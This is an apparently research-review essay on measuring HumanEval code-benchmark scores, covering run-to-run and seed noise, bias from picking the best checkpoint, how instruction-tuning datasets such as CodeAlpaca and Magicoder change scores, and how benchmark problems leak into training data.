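Readers can't distinguish these cases from two published scores alone, so papers should also publish the result for each problem. A better model normally fails some problems that a worse one solves. Eval-Arena, a project that compared thousands of pairs of models on code and other benchmarks, found that this always happened, according to Ecosyste.ms' copy of its README.

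### How much repeated runs can buy

Running a benchmark several times reduces only the prediction noise. With R runs on N problems, the variance of a model's score is

(data variance + prediction variance / R) / N

Zhou and colleagues measured both parts for 16 models on 99 recent LeetCode problems, with five runs per problem. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for 80% of the problems, so there was little prediction noise to remove. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the 95% interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model whose results varied most. Repetition would probably help more at temperatures above the 0.3 they used.

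Zhou and colleagues' finding is compatible with Wang's table, where averaging cuts the threshold for a paired comparison from 8 points to between 2 and 4. Zhou and colleagues describe the score of a single model, which contains all of the data noise. In a paired comparison, most of that noise cancels, so prediction noise makes up much more of what is left. Averaging 20 runs can therefore help a lot in determining whether fine-tuning changed a model's score, even though it adds little precision to the score itself.

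Five runs on 99 problems produce 495 results, but these are not independent trials, because five attempts at one problem give much less information than one attempt at each of five problems. GPT-4.1 passed 59.6% of its 495 attempts. The interval around that score has to be 18.2 points wide to allow for a new set of problems, but only 4.1 points wide to cover repeat runs on the same 99. Treating all 495 results as independent gives 8.6 points, which is too narrow for the first purpose and too wide for the second. With intervals that allow for new problems, and with every model tested on the same problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were too close to separate.

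Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs as a pilot, mainly to estimate how large each kind of noise is. After that, adding problems usually helps more than adding runs. HumanEval's problem set is fixed, so adding problems means using another benchmark as well.

### Are the 164 problems a fixed set or a sample?

Ortin treats the 164 problems as fixed. The SafeLLM4SE method repeats the whole benchmark until the 95% interval for the mean score is at most one percentage point wide, which took 30 runs for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 67 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Qwen's interval, 81.9% to 82.9%, estimates the model's average score over unlimited runs on the same problems.

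If the problems are a sample, the interval is much wider. Qwen's standard deviation of 2.04 points between runs implies a prediction variance of 164 × 0.0204² = 0.068. The total variance is 0.824 × 0.176 = 0.145, which leaves 0.077 for data variance. With these figures, the formula above gives a standard error of 2.2 points after 67 runs and an interval from about 78% to 87%, which thousands more runs would hardly narrow.

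Gemini's lead is large enough to hold whether or not we allow for new problems. Ortin estimates it at 11.0 points, with an interval from 10.3 to 11.6. Allowing for new problems, without the benefit of pairing, widens the interval to roughly 5.7 to 16.3 points, which is still above zero. For a three-point lead, the two approaches could easily give opposite conclusions.

Ortin also compares the two models' runs as independent samples. This is correct for a fixed set of problems, since no run of one model is linked to a particular run of the other. Pairing the models' results by problem matters when the problems are treated as a random sample.

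Wang argues that uncertainty from the choice of questions should nearly always count, because people use a benchmark to estimate an underlying ability. The exceptions are tests where the specific questions are the goal, such as a driving test with a published list of questions. Zhou and colleagues report intervals both with and without this uncertainty. They concede that treating their problems as a sample is an idealisation, since they took the most recent ones rather than drawing at random from a defined population. HumanEval's hand-written problems weren't drawn that way either.

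Whether to treat HumanEval's problems as a fixed set should depend on the claim. A fixed set is the right assumption for checking whether someone else would reproduce a score. The claim that fine-tuning made a model better at programming extends to problems outside the benchmark, so it needs the wider interval, though even that covers only problems like HumanEval's.

### Training again with another seed

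None of these intervals fully accounts for the randomness of training. The seed sets the order of the training examples and, with LoRA, the starting values of the added matrices. A second run on the same data with a different seed therefore produces a different model with a different score.

A paired test accounts for part of the variation between seeds. If a new seed flips individual problems independently, some from fail to pass and others from pass to fail, the test already counts similar flips among the changed results. But if a seed makes the model worse on many problems at once, the test may give a tiny p-value for a difference caused by an unlucky run. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. Significant differences were more frequent than chance predicts on one question-answering benchmark and less frequent on another.

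Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, describe being misled by variation between training runs. They were fine-tuning models with LoRA to reason in Greek, and had built five more training sets because accuracy wouldn't improve. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and the models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a reasoning test with greedy decoding. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or method they had been interpreting. The low-scoring model failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of the questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so formatting may explain part of its lower score. They calculated that reliably detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 training runs per method, and that an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40.

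Code models seem to vary less in most studies, but not all. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same data in the same order, changing only the initial weights. The models' final HumanEval scores averaged 11.9%. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) generated new synthetic data and repeated the fine-tuning four times for each of three models, using a benchmark for an unfamiliar code library. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning on code with three seeds. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can improve other models, reports three training seeds for each agent's work on Qwen3-4B-Base.

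| Study | What differed between runs | Standard deviation of code scores |
|---|---|---|
| Madaan and colleagues | Initial weights | 1.75 points |
| *To See is Not to Master* | Synthetic data and training seed | 0.33–1.49 points |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, 32B model | Training seed | Under 0.5 points |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, 7B model | Training seed | About 0.7–1.0 points |
| *ParetoRSI-Gym*, Claude Code | Training seed | 1.7 points |
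| *ParetoRSI-Gym*, Codex | Training seed | 6.9 points |

A standard deviation estimated from three runs is very rough, since the true value could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. Still, the runs in the last row varied so much that a single one could easily have shown a gain of several points, even though the models trained by Codex averaged 63.9% on code, about a point below the starting model's 65.0%.

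In the before-and-after example, adding a seed standard deviation of 1.5 points would raise the standard error from 3.3 to at most √(3.3² + 1.5²) = 3.6 points. A seed standard deviation of 6.9 points would raise it to at most 7.6. When a paper compares two fine-tuning methods, seed variation affects both scores, because both models come from random training runs. *Projected Distillation* calls seed variation the dominant source of error for claims about a method rather than one particular trained model. Training several times and averaging the scores reduces this error, but many experiments report a single run.

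Large differences need less of this caution. In *To See is Not to Master*, fine-tuning raised the average pass@1 of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 23.4% to 47.8%, a gain many times larger than the variation between runs.

### The best of ten checkpoints

Training software usually saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, as it trains. Testing ten checkpoints on HumanEval and reporting only the best score inflates the result, just as reporting the best score from several sampling temperatures does.

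We can calculate this bias if the scores vary independently around the same true value. The chance that all ten are less than x standard deviations above that value is Φ(x)^10, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The best of the ten is therefore 1.54 standard deviations too high on average. The last column of the table uses Ortin's standard deviation of 2.0 points.

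| Equal candidates | Average bias, in standard deviations | Average bias, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 |

A researcher who tries five learning rates and tests ten checkpoints of each has 50 candidates. Picking the best of them could by itself raise the score by about 4 points, half of the 8-point threshold for a paired comparison.

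Checkpoints from one training run are similar to each other, which reduces the bias. If the correlation between their scores is ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 would halve it from 3.1 points to about 1.5.

In *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code*, Rubin (2026) pretrained small models on different mixtures of Python code and synthetic data, fine-tuned each on OpenCodeInstruct for 1,000 updates, and tested a checkpoint on HumanEval every 100 updates. The main result, labeled "Best over steps", is the highest pass@20 among the ten checkpoints. Rubin estimates that choosing the best checkpoint this way inflates the scores by 0.2 to 1.6 points. When Rubin resampled HumanEval's 164 problems to simulate new test sets, the checkpoint that had originally scored highest did so again only 32 to 73% of the time, depending on the run.

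The paper's uncertainty table compares three mixtures with a baseline pretrained without synthetic data. The baseline solved 27 problems at least once in 20 samples.

| Largest synthetic source | Problems solved | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Curated tasks | 31 | −1.8 to 6.7 points |
| OpenCodeInstruct | 33 | −0.6 to 7.9 points |
| Tasks from the research literature | 33 | −1.2 to 8.5 points |

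All three intervals include zero, and they account for the selection because Rubin repeated the selection in every resample. In one of the comparisons, the new mixture gained ten problems and lost four (exact sign test, p = 0.18). The paper's main result is that a mixture with 25% curated tasks beat pure OpenCodeInstruct by 3.1 points, or five problems. The gap is also small at pass@20, though Rubin reports a clearer separation at pass@5.

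Rubin selected checkpoints the same way for every mixture, so much of the bias should cancel in these comparisons. It doesn't cancel in an ordinary before-and-after experiment, which compares a single score for the base model with the best of ten for the tuned model.

Testing many datasets or methods also makes false positives more likely. If ten datasets have no effect, there is a 40% chance that at least one shows a gain or loss with p < 0.05, assuming the tests are independent. Holm's correction accounts for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is too large. Chandrahas applied it to the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8 to 1.3 points, were not significant.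 Chandrahas had no results for individual questions and so had to use an unpaired test; a paired test might have found more of the gaps significant. But HumanEval has 1/86 as many questions, so gaps of about a point can't be reliably detected there without heavy averaging.

Choosing a checkpoint may not be worth the trouble. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) examined 75 fine-tuning runs, mostly on mathematics. They chose the best checkpoint using half of the test questions. It beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 points on those questions, but by only 0.05 points on the other half. Choosing by accuracy on about 300 separate validation examples gained 0.01 points, with an interval from −0.33 to 0.35. Choosing by validation loss, which is common, did worse than keeping the final checkpoint.

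Their study didn't include code, but it suggests that a researcher loses little by deciding in advance to report the final checkpoint. A researcher can also average the results of several checkpoints instead of taking the best. In one of Wang's examples, which compared two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, averaging each problem's result over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

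## What does fine-tuning on CodeAlpaca and its successors do to the score?

Fine-tuning on instruction data usually raises a base model's HumanEval score, sometimes by more than 20 points. CodeAlpaca is one of the weaker datasets for this, and the best-controlled comparison shows no sign that it helped.

### One base model, one dataset at a time

Wang, He and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B separately on several datasets and tested the models with greedy decoding. Three of the datasets overlapped with HumanEval, so they removed the matching examples before training ("cleaned" in the table). XCoder is their own selection from the available datasets. LiveCodeBench is a benchmark continually updated with new problems from programming contests.

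| Training data | Examples | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAlpaca | 20,000 | 30.5% | 25.6% | 0.0% |
| StarCoder2-Self-Align | 50,000 | 37.8% | 34.8% | 9.5% |
| OSS-Instruct | 75,000 | 54.3% | 50.0% | 12.8% |
| Code-Feedback, cleaned | 64,000 | 56.7% | 51.8% | 14.8% |
| XCoder | 80,000 | 57.3% | 53.0% | 16.8% |
| Codefuse Evol-Instruct, cleaned | 66,000 | 59.1% | 53.7% | 12.3% |
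| Magicoder Evol-Instruct, cleaned | 100,000 | 65.9% | 59.8% | 13.0% |

The table has no score for the untuned Llama-3-8B, but *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (Sivapiran and Uddin, 2026) reports 37.2% on HumanEval and 32.3% on HumanEval+, measured with EvalPlus. Compared with that baseline, fine-tuning on the OSS-Instruct data added 17 points, and fine-tuning on the cleaned Magicoder Evol-Instruct data added almost 29. The CodeAlpaca model solved 11 fewer problems than the untuned model on each version of HumanEval.

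A fall of 6.7 points could be chance, and the two groups may have used different prompts, so this doesn't prove that CodeAlpaca did harm. But the comparison may also understate the fall, because Sivapiran and Uddin's setup seems to score some base models too low. It gives CodeLlama-7B only 3.0%, while *WaveCoder* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists that model at 33.5%. If the setup also underrated Llama-3-8B, the real starting score was above 37.2%.

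The CodeAlpaca model's 0.0% on LiveCodeBench is strange, because the same model solved 50 HumanEval problems and 11.9% of BigCodeBench. The percentages in the LiveCodeBench column fit a set of 400 problems, 142 of them easy, and the next-weakest model solved 35 of the easy ones. Many contest problems require a complete program that reads input and prints a result, so the CodeAlpaca model may have answered in a form that the harness couldn't run. Some of its HumanEval failures could have a similar cause.

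### Earlier experiments with CodeAlpaca

CodeAlpaca did better in two studies from 2023. Yu and colleagues trained StarCoder, which scored 33.6% untuned, on samples of different sizes. With 1,000 CodeAlpaca examples it scored 41.7%, with 5,000 it scored 45.7%, and with all 20,000 it scored 47.0%. The first thousand examples therefore produced 60% of the gain. (They used LoRA for small samples and full fine-tuning for the whole set, so the sizes aren't strictly comparable.)

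Some of the 13.4-point gain may come from differences in how the scores were measured. Yu and colleagues took scores from other papers where they could, and their results mix greedy decoding with sampling. The gain is also hard to credit to CodeAlpaca's code, since StarCoder scored almost as high (46.4%) after training on Muennighoff and colleagues' chat dialogues.

In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA-13B on twelve instruction datasets, with every example in the same chat format. They measured pass@10 on HumanEval, so the scores are not comparable with pass@1 scores. The answer lengths are averages, presumably in tokens.

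| Training data | Answer length | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.6% |
| Self-Instruct | 29 | 12.5% |
| SuperNI | 39 | 12.9% |
| Flan V2 | 31 | 16.8% |
| CoT | 53 | 23.7% |
| Unnatural Instructions | 24 | 23.9% |
| Baize | 53 | 28.7% |
| Alpaca | 65 | 29.9% |
| Dolly | 91 | 31.0% |
| Open Assistant 1 | 213 | 31.9% |
| ShareGPT | 358 | 34.1% |
| CodeAlpaca | 68 | 34.2% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 162 | 36.6% |

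CodeAlpaca raised the score by 5.6 points, more than any other dataset except GPT4-Alpaca, which consists of general instructions with answers by GPT-4. CodeAlpaca hardly changed the model's factual knowledge (from 42.3% to 42.5% on MMLU) but lowered its score on a multilingual question-answering test from 43.2 to 38.9.

The six datasets in the table whose answers average 53 tokens or fewer left the score unchanged or lowered it, and the six with longer answers all raised it. Length may not be the cause, since HumanEval solutions are short too. SuperNI and Flan V2 come from older language-processing datasets, where the answer is often a word or a label, and a model trained on them may learn to answer a programming request just as briefly.

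The base model matters at least as much as the data. Wang, Ivison and colleagues fine-tuned four base models of about 7 billion parameters on the same mixture of seven datasets, including CodeAlpaca. Their pass@10 scores then ranged from 8.9% for OPT to 33.9% for LLaMA-2. Readers therefore can't infer much about the fine-tuning data from a model's score unless the paper also gives the base model's score.

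It is unclear why CodeAlpaca helped StarCoder but not Llama-3-8B. The two base models have similar HumanEval scores, so Llama-3-8B wasn't simply too good to benefit. The studies used different training settings, prompts and harnesses, any of which could have affected the results.

### WizardCoder, Magicoder and WaveCoder

HumanEval gains of 15 to 30 points came to look normal with three model families from 2023: WizardCoder, Magicoder and WaveCoder. WizardCoder was fine-tuned on Evol-Instruct data, Magicoder on OSS-Instruct data, and the stronger Magicoder-S on both. For WaveCoder, Yu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write about 20,000 examples from open-source code, covering four tasks (writing, summarising, translating and repairing code), and GPT-4 checked them. The table shows scores that Yu and colleagues measured or collected.

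| Model | Examples | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder, untuned | – | 33.6% | 43.3% |
| WaveCoder | 20,000 | 50.5% | 51.0% |
| WizardCoder | 78,000 | 57.3% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, untuned | – | 49.4% | 60.6% |
| WaveCoder | 20,000 | 64.0% | 62.8% |
| Magicoder | 75,000 | 66.5% | 60.4% |
| WaveCoder-Pro (answers by GPT-4) | 20,000 | 72.0% | 63.6% |
| Magicoder-S | 185,000 | 76.8% | 64.6% |
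| WaveCoder-Ultra | 130,000 | 78.6% | 64.4% |

The HumanEval gains are far larger than the MBPP gains, although both benchmarks consist of short Python problems. On DeepSeek-Coder, HumanEval rose by 15 to 29 points, while MBPP changed by −0.2 to +4.0. If the models had become much better at programming in general, MBPP should have risen more. One possible reason for the gap is that Yu and colleagues put solved examples in the MBPP prompts. If the base models were given such examples too, the prompts already showed what form the answer should take, and tuning had less to add. Another is that the training data resembled HumanEval more than MBPP.

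Evol-Instruct works in rounds, so its users have to decide when to stop. Stopping at the round with the best HumanEval score selects on the test set, which biases the score in the same way as picking the best of several checkpoints.

### A stronger teacher

Researchers have to keep the instructions fixed to isolate the effect of the model that writes the answers. Yu and colleagues did this for WaveCoder-Pro by having GPT-4 rewrite the answers to the same 20,000 instructions, which raised the score from 64.0% to 72.0%, or by 13 problems. The Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca datasets allow a similar comparison, because they have the same number of instructions of almost the same average length. LLaMA-13B reached a pass@10 of 36.6% when fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers and 29.9% when fine-tuned on those of text-davinci-003. But GPT-4's answers were two and a half times as long, so this comparison can't separate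 the effect of better answers from that of more detailed ones.

A model can improve without a stronger teacher. Sivapiran and Uddin had each model generate its own coding tasks and several answers, then ran the answers and kept only those that passed tests. Training Llama-3-8B on about 65,000 of its own answers raised its score from 37.2% to 47.0%. The StarCoder2-Self-Align dataset was made with a closely related procedure, but StarCoder2 generated the data. Its answers had also passed tests, but training Llama-3-8B on them raised its score by only one problem. Sivapiran and Uddin cite earlier evidence that models learn more efficiently from text that resembles their own output, which fits this difference. But the two results come from different groups, so the difference may have other causes.

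### Longer and harder tasks

WizardCoder scored 10.3 points higher than the StarCoder model that Yu and colleagues trained on CodeAlpaca. Its training tasks were harder, but it also had about four times as many examples, and ChatGPT wrote the answers instead of text-davinci-003. This comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed to the higher score.

Wang, He and colleagues ran a cleaner test, though on LiveCodeBench rather than HumanEval. They selected 40,000 examples from a single pool in several ways and trained Llama-3-8B on each selection. The model scored 11.5% with a random selection, 13.0% with the longest instructions, and 13.6% with the instructions that a trained scorer rated most complex. Harder tasks seem to help, but the largest difference is about eight problems out of 400.

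They also rated the answers in the pool by having a model write tests and counting how many tests each answer passed. CodeAlpaca supplied only 2% of the 160,000 best answers, the smallest share of any source. This is partly because CodeAlpaca is small and the pool already favored long, complex examples. Still, a low share is what one would expect from a dataset whose answers nobody ran.

### The form of the answer

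The score rises quickly, which suggests that much of the gain comes from learning how to answer. A thousand CodeAlpaca examples are plenty to teach StarCoder a template, but they can't teach it much programming that it hadn't seen in its original training on code.

The mix of tasks in the training data also has a large effect. When Yu and colleagues removed all the code-writing examples from WaveCoder's data, DeepSeek-Coder's score fell from 64.0% to 53.6%, still 4.2 points above the untuned model. Training only on examples of summarising, translating and repairing code therefore still gave a modest gain. Most of the gain depended on the code-writing examples, though removing them also shrank the dataset by more than half.

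Fine-tuning a model without examples of a task can make it worse at that task. The untuned model fixed 29.0% of the bugs in HumanEvalFix, a bug-repair version of HumanEval in six programming languages. After fine-tuning on all four kinds of task, it fixed 49.4%, but without the repair examples it fixed only 15.7%. It probably responded to repair requests in a way that suited the other tasks, rather than forgetting how to program, since it still solved 60.9% of HumanEval.

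### New skill or more reliable answers

*S0 Tuning* (2026) reports pass@1, pass@5 and pass@10 on 84 held-out HumanEval problems, averaged over three seeds, for a model that combines recurrent and attention layers.

| Method | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 41.9% | 64.2% | 69.4% |
| LoRA | 56.3% | 64.1% | 66.7% |
| The paper's own method | 70.3% | 84.5% | 88.5% |

LoRA raised pass@1 by 14.4 points but left pass@5 unchanged and slightly lowered pass@10, so it seems mainly to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. The paper's own method raised all three scores, so tuning can also improve pass@10. Even then, the model may not have learned anything new about programming, since tuning may have brought out knowledge that rarely appeared in ten samples before.

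### Training only on mathematics

HumanEval scores can rise after training that includes no code data. In *Sharpen Without Search*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) trained four models on school-level mathematics questions, then tested them on HumanEval with four samples per problem.

| Model | Before | After | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 76.5% | 81.9% | 1.8 to 8.8 points |
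| Qwen3-14B-Base | 80.2% | 83.7% | 0.3 to 6.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.4% | 68.1% | 0.8 to 8.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 42.5% | 47.9% | 1.1 to 9.8 points |

The gains range from 3.5 to 5.3 points. (A second version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained with another setting, gained 4.0 points, with an interval that just includes zero.)

The training didn't use the correct answers to the mathematics questions. The model wrote 16 candidate answers per question, and a frozen copy of the original model scored them. Training then favored the complete answers to which the original model assigned the highest probability. The target distribution raised each complete answer's original probability to the fourth power and rescaled the results. For example, if a correct answer has a probability of 20% and eight wrong answers have 10% each, the fourth powers are 0.0016 for the correct answer and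 0.0001 for each wrong one. The correct answer's share therefore rises to 0.0016/0.0024, or 67%. If the most probable answer is wrong, its share rises in the same way.

The gain on HumanEval must therefore come from a change in how the models use knowledge they already had. Less random output probably explains part of it, because the HumanEval tests used each model's default sampling settings. On a mathematics benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 23.0 points when both versions ran at a temperature of 1, but only 8.4 points when both ran at 0.25.

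For comparison, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the same kind of questions with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards correct answers. The model's HumanEval score rose by 2.0 points, but the result is inconclusive because the interval, from −1.7 to 5.6, includes zero.

Mathematics data can also lower the score. In *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned three base models on 40,000 worked solutions from the dataset MetaMathQA, with three seeds each. HumanEval scores fell from 28.1% to 18.3% for Llama-3.2-3B, from 35.4% to 30.5% for Gemma-3-4B and from 61.6% to 59.2% for Qwen3.5-9B. These models imitated solutions from a fixed dataset, while the models in *Sharpen Without Search* learned from their own answers. That may explain why only the latter improved, though the studies also used different models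 and amounts of training.

### Overlap with the test

Training data that contains reworded HumanEval problems can raise the score without improving the model on anything else. Wang, He and colleagues found that the cleaned Magicoder Evol-Instruct data beat OSS-Instruct by 11.6 points on HumanEval but by only 0.2 on LiveCodeBench. Better data should have helped on both. They suspect that their cleaning, which looked for shared word sequences, missed some of the leaked problems. None of the comparisons of teachers, task difficulty or dataset size can rule out such leakage, because a stronger teacher or a larger dataset may also produce more examples that resemble HumanEval.

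### How current research uses the experiment

The table gives the HumanEval effects in six studies from 2026.

| Study | What it tests | Effect on pass@1 | Training runs per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ProLand* | An optimiser for LoRA | +6.1 points over AdamW on Qwen2.5-3B | Apparently 1 |
| *Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning* | Selecting 40% of the OSS-Instruct data | +1.8 points over random selection | 3 |
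| Wu and colleagues | Selecting which tokens of mathematics data to train on | +14.0 points over full tuning on Llama-3.2-3B, −3.1 on Qwen3.5-9B | 3 |
| Sivapiran and Uddin | Training on pairs of good and bad answers | −6.7 to +15.8 points over the starting model | Apparently 1 |
| *S0 Tuning* | A new adaptation method | +28.4 points over the untuned model | 3 |
| Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues | Sharpening with mathematics questions | +3.5 to +5.3 points over the starting model | Apparently 1 |

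("Apparently 1" means that the paper's HumanEval table gives a single value per setting, with no spread across seeds.)

Many of the claimed gains are small enough that an untuned learning rate could explain them. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 variants of LoRA in more than 3,000 experiments on language and image tasks. The results depended more on the learning rate than on any other setting, and ordinary LoRA with well-chosen settings matched or beat most of the variants. A new method can therefore appear better because researchers tuned its learning rate more carefully than the baseline's.

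A method's lead often disappears on another benchmark or model. On MBPP, ProLand's optimiser was only 0.5 points ahead of AdamW. On Llama-3.2-3B, AdamW beat three of the newer optimisers on MBPP and lost to the same three on HumanEval, by one to three points.

The data-selection study shows another sign of noise. In a test with eight GPUs, training CodeLlama-Python-7B on a random 42% of the OSS-Instruct data gave 50.1%, while a smaller random sample of 31% gave 52.7%. Less data of the same kind should not improve a model, so a 2.6-point difference between two methods in this setup would not mean much either. The full dataset gave 56.7%, while Wei and colleagues reported 60.4% for the same model and data in 2023.

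In Sivapiran and Uddin's experiments, the effect of further training depended on the starting model. They fine-tuned each model on its own correct answers, then applied one of two methods that also use its failed answers. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains a model to prefer the good answer in each pair. BoNBoN trains it to imitate the best of several samples and avoid the worst. With DPO, the base version of Llama-3-8B rose from 37.2% to 53.0%. The official instruction-tuned version fell from 61.0% to 56.1% with DPO and to 54.3% with BoNBoN. Across all five instruction-tuned models, BoNBoN lowered the HumanEval score of four and left the fifth unchanged.

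Relative figures can make small changes look dramatic. CodeLlama-7B's HumanEval score fell from 3.0% to 1.8%, or from five solved problems to three, which Sivapiran and Uddin describe as a 40% drop and a catastrophic failure. Yu and colleagues list the same base model at 33.5%, so the bigger problem is probably how Sivapiran and Uddin prompted the model or extracted its code.

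## How do HumanEval problems get into training data, and can they be found?

HumanEval problems get into training data in three main ways. Developers collect copies of the benchmark along with other code from the web. Teacher models trained on the problems reproduce them in synthetic data. Some problems are such common exercises that people and models write them independently. Exact copies are easy to find, but reworded problems are much harder to find, and it is often unclear whether they should count as contamination.

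### Copies of the benchmark

Since HumanEval's release, many people have copied it into their own GitHub repositories. Matton, Sherborne and colleagues searched public GitHub repositories for each of the 164 prompts (*On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, 2024). They found every prompt at least 43 times, with a median of 99. Many of the hits were exact duplicates, which suggests that people had copied the whole dataset. A developer who trains a base model on code from GitHub will therefore collect many copies of HumanEval unless a filter removes them.

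Filters often miss some of the HumanEval material in training data. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched two large public training sets for HumanEval's reference solutions. The Pile contained matches for 12.2% of the solutions and The Stack for 18.9%, even though The Stack had already gone through a filter that looked for HumanEval's text. Some of these matches are probably coincidences, since the reference solution to a problem like `strlen` is a single obvious line.

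HumanEval problems can also get into training data through a company's own service. People who test a commercial model send it HumanEval prompts, sometimes reworded or in a new format. If the company uses a sample of real requests as training data, the next model learns from them. When Matton and colleagues gave one commercial system HumanEval prompts shortened to make the task ambiguous, it still returned the exact reference solutions.

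### Teacher models that know the test

A language model that has learned HumanEval's problems can include them in the instructions it generates for other models, and strong teacher models may well have learned them. According to *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report found that 25% of HumanEval had contaminated the training data.

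Yu and colleagues looked for such leakage when they built WaveCoder's training data. They found the training example closest to each HumanEval solution using an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers (vectors) so that similar texts get similar vectors. For two HumanEval problems, the table shows the closest examples in CodeAlpaca and in Evol-CodeAlpaca, an open reproduction of the Evol-Instruct data. Identical texts would score 100.

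| HumanEval problem | Nearest in Evol-CodeAlpaca | Nearest in CodeAlpaca |
|---|---|---|
| `has_close_elements`: are any two numbers closer than a threshold? | Same name and task (94.3) | Find the pair whose sum is closest to a target (87.5) |
| `make_a_pile`: count the stones in each level of a pile | Same name, one extra parameter (94.4) | List the numbers from 0 to n − 1 (85.0) |

In `make_a_pile`, the first of n levels has n stones, and each further level has two more. Two people are unlikely to invent both that task and that name, so the Evol-CodeAlpaca example almost certainly derives from HumanEval, either through the teacher having memorized the problem or through an example in its prompt. The teacher's answer is wrong because its function always starts with three stones, as in HumanEval's example for n = 3. For n = 4, it returns `[3, 5, 7, 9]` instead of `[4, 6, 8, 10]`.

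The CodeAlpaca examples most similar to these two problems are different tasks. HumanEval problems could enter OSS-Instruct data another way, because its tasks are inspired by snippets of open-source code, which might include one of the many copies on GitHub.

### A limited supply of exercises

A teacher model that had never been trained on HumanEval would still generate some of its problems. Matton and colleagues point out that there are a limited number of short, self-contained, interview-style tasks, while synthetic datasets contain tens of thousands to millions of examples. Such datasets may cover most of these tasks. Yu and colleagues likewise attribute the overlap they found to the fact that the benchmarks contain some of the most basic problems in programming.

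This kind of coincidence is hard to tell from real leakage. Matton and colleagues wrote 161 new Python problems in a similar format and found that they were less similar to two synthetic training datasets than HumanEval's problems were. HumanEval may have leaked into those datasets, but the new problems were also harder, and teacher models may write fewer hard tasks. Matton and colleagues leave the question open.

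### The 21 problems in CodeAlpaca

Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each HumanEval problem with the most similar example in CodeAlpaca. It flagged 21 of the 164 problems (12.8%) as having a semantic duplicate there, meaning an example that poses the same task in different words or code. This is one of the pairs:

| | HumanEval | CodeAlpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "sum_to_n is a function that sums numbers from 1 to n." | "Create a code that summation of all numbers between 1 to n." |
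| Function name | `sum_to_n` | `sum_all_nums` |
| Solution | `sum(range(n + 1))` | A loop that adds each number to a total |

The task is the same, but nothing here suggests copying. The names and the code differ, and almost any programming course could include an exercise on adding up the numbers from 1 to n. text-davinci-003 could easily have written it without having seen HumanEval.

CodeAlpaca isn't unusual in this respect. The table shows how many HumanEval problems had a duplicate in each dataset that Yang and colleagues checked.

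| Dataset | Examples searched | Problems flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The Stack (4 GB sample) | 500,000 | 31 (18.9%) |
| StarCoder's training data (2.4 GB sample) | 500,000 | 26 (15.9%) |
| CodeExercise-Python | 27,000 | 26 (15.9%) |
| CodeAlpaca | 20,000 | 21 (12.8%) |
| RedPajama (16 GB sample) | 1,625,000 | 14 (8.5%) |
| Evol-Instruct-Code | 78,300 | 13 (7.9%) |
| Rosetta Code | 4,260 | 4 (2.4%) |

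The Stack, StarCoder's data and RedPajama are used to train base models, and the searched samples cover only part of each. Many base models have therefore been trained on some of these exercises before any fine-tuning on CodeAlpaca. The duplicate that Yang and colleagues show from RedPajama is another textbook function, which converts a number to a different base.

Researchers disagree about whether such overlap is contamination. Yang and colleagues say it is, because training on reworded test problems can greatly raise a score. *TRACER* (Di, Huang and Zhang, 2026) leaves trivial tasks, such as sums, averages and simple list operations, out of its contamination reports, so the `sum_to_n` pair would probably not count as contamination there.

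If the score is meant to show that a model can solve unfamiliar problems, it makes no difference whether an example came from HumanEval or from a teacher model's general knowledge, since the model has been trained on the task either way. But a duplicate of a very easy problem can't raise the score much, because the base model probably solves that problem already. The difficulty of the other 20 problems matters more than where the examples came from.

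### Matching text and code

The oldest decontamination method is to search for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. Software flags a training example if it shares any n-gram with a test problem. OpenAI used 13-grams for GPT-3 and 50-character matches for GPT-4. The method is fast and reliably finds exact copies.

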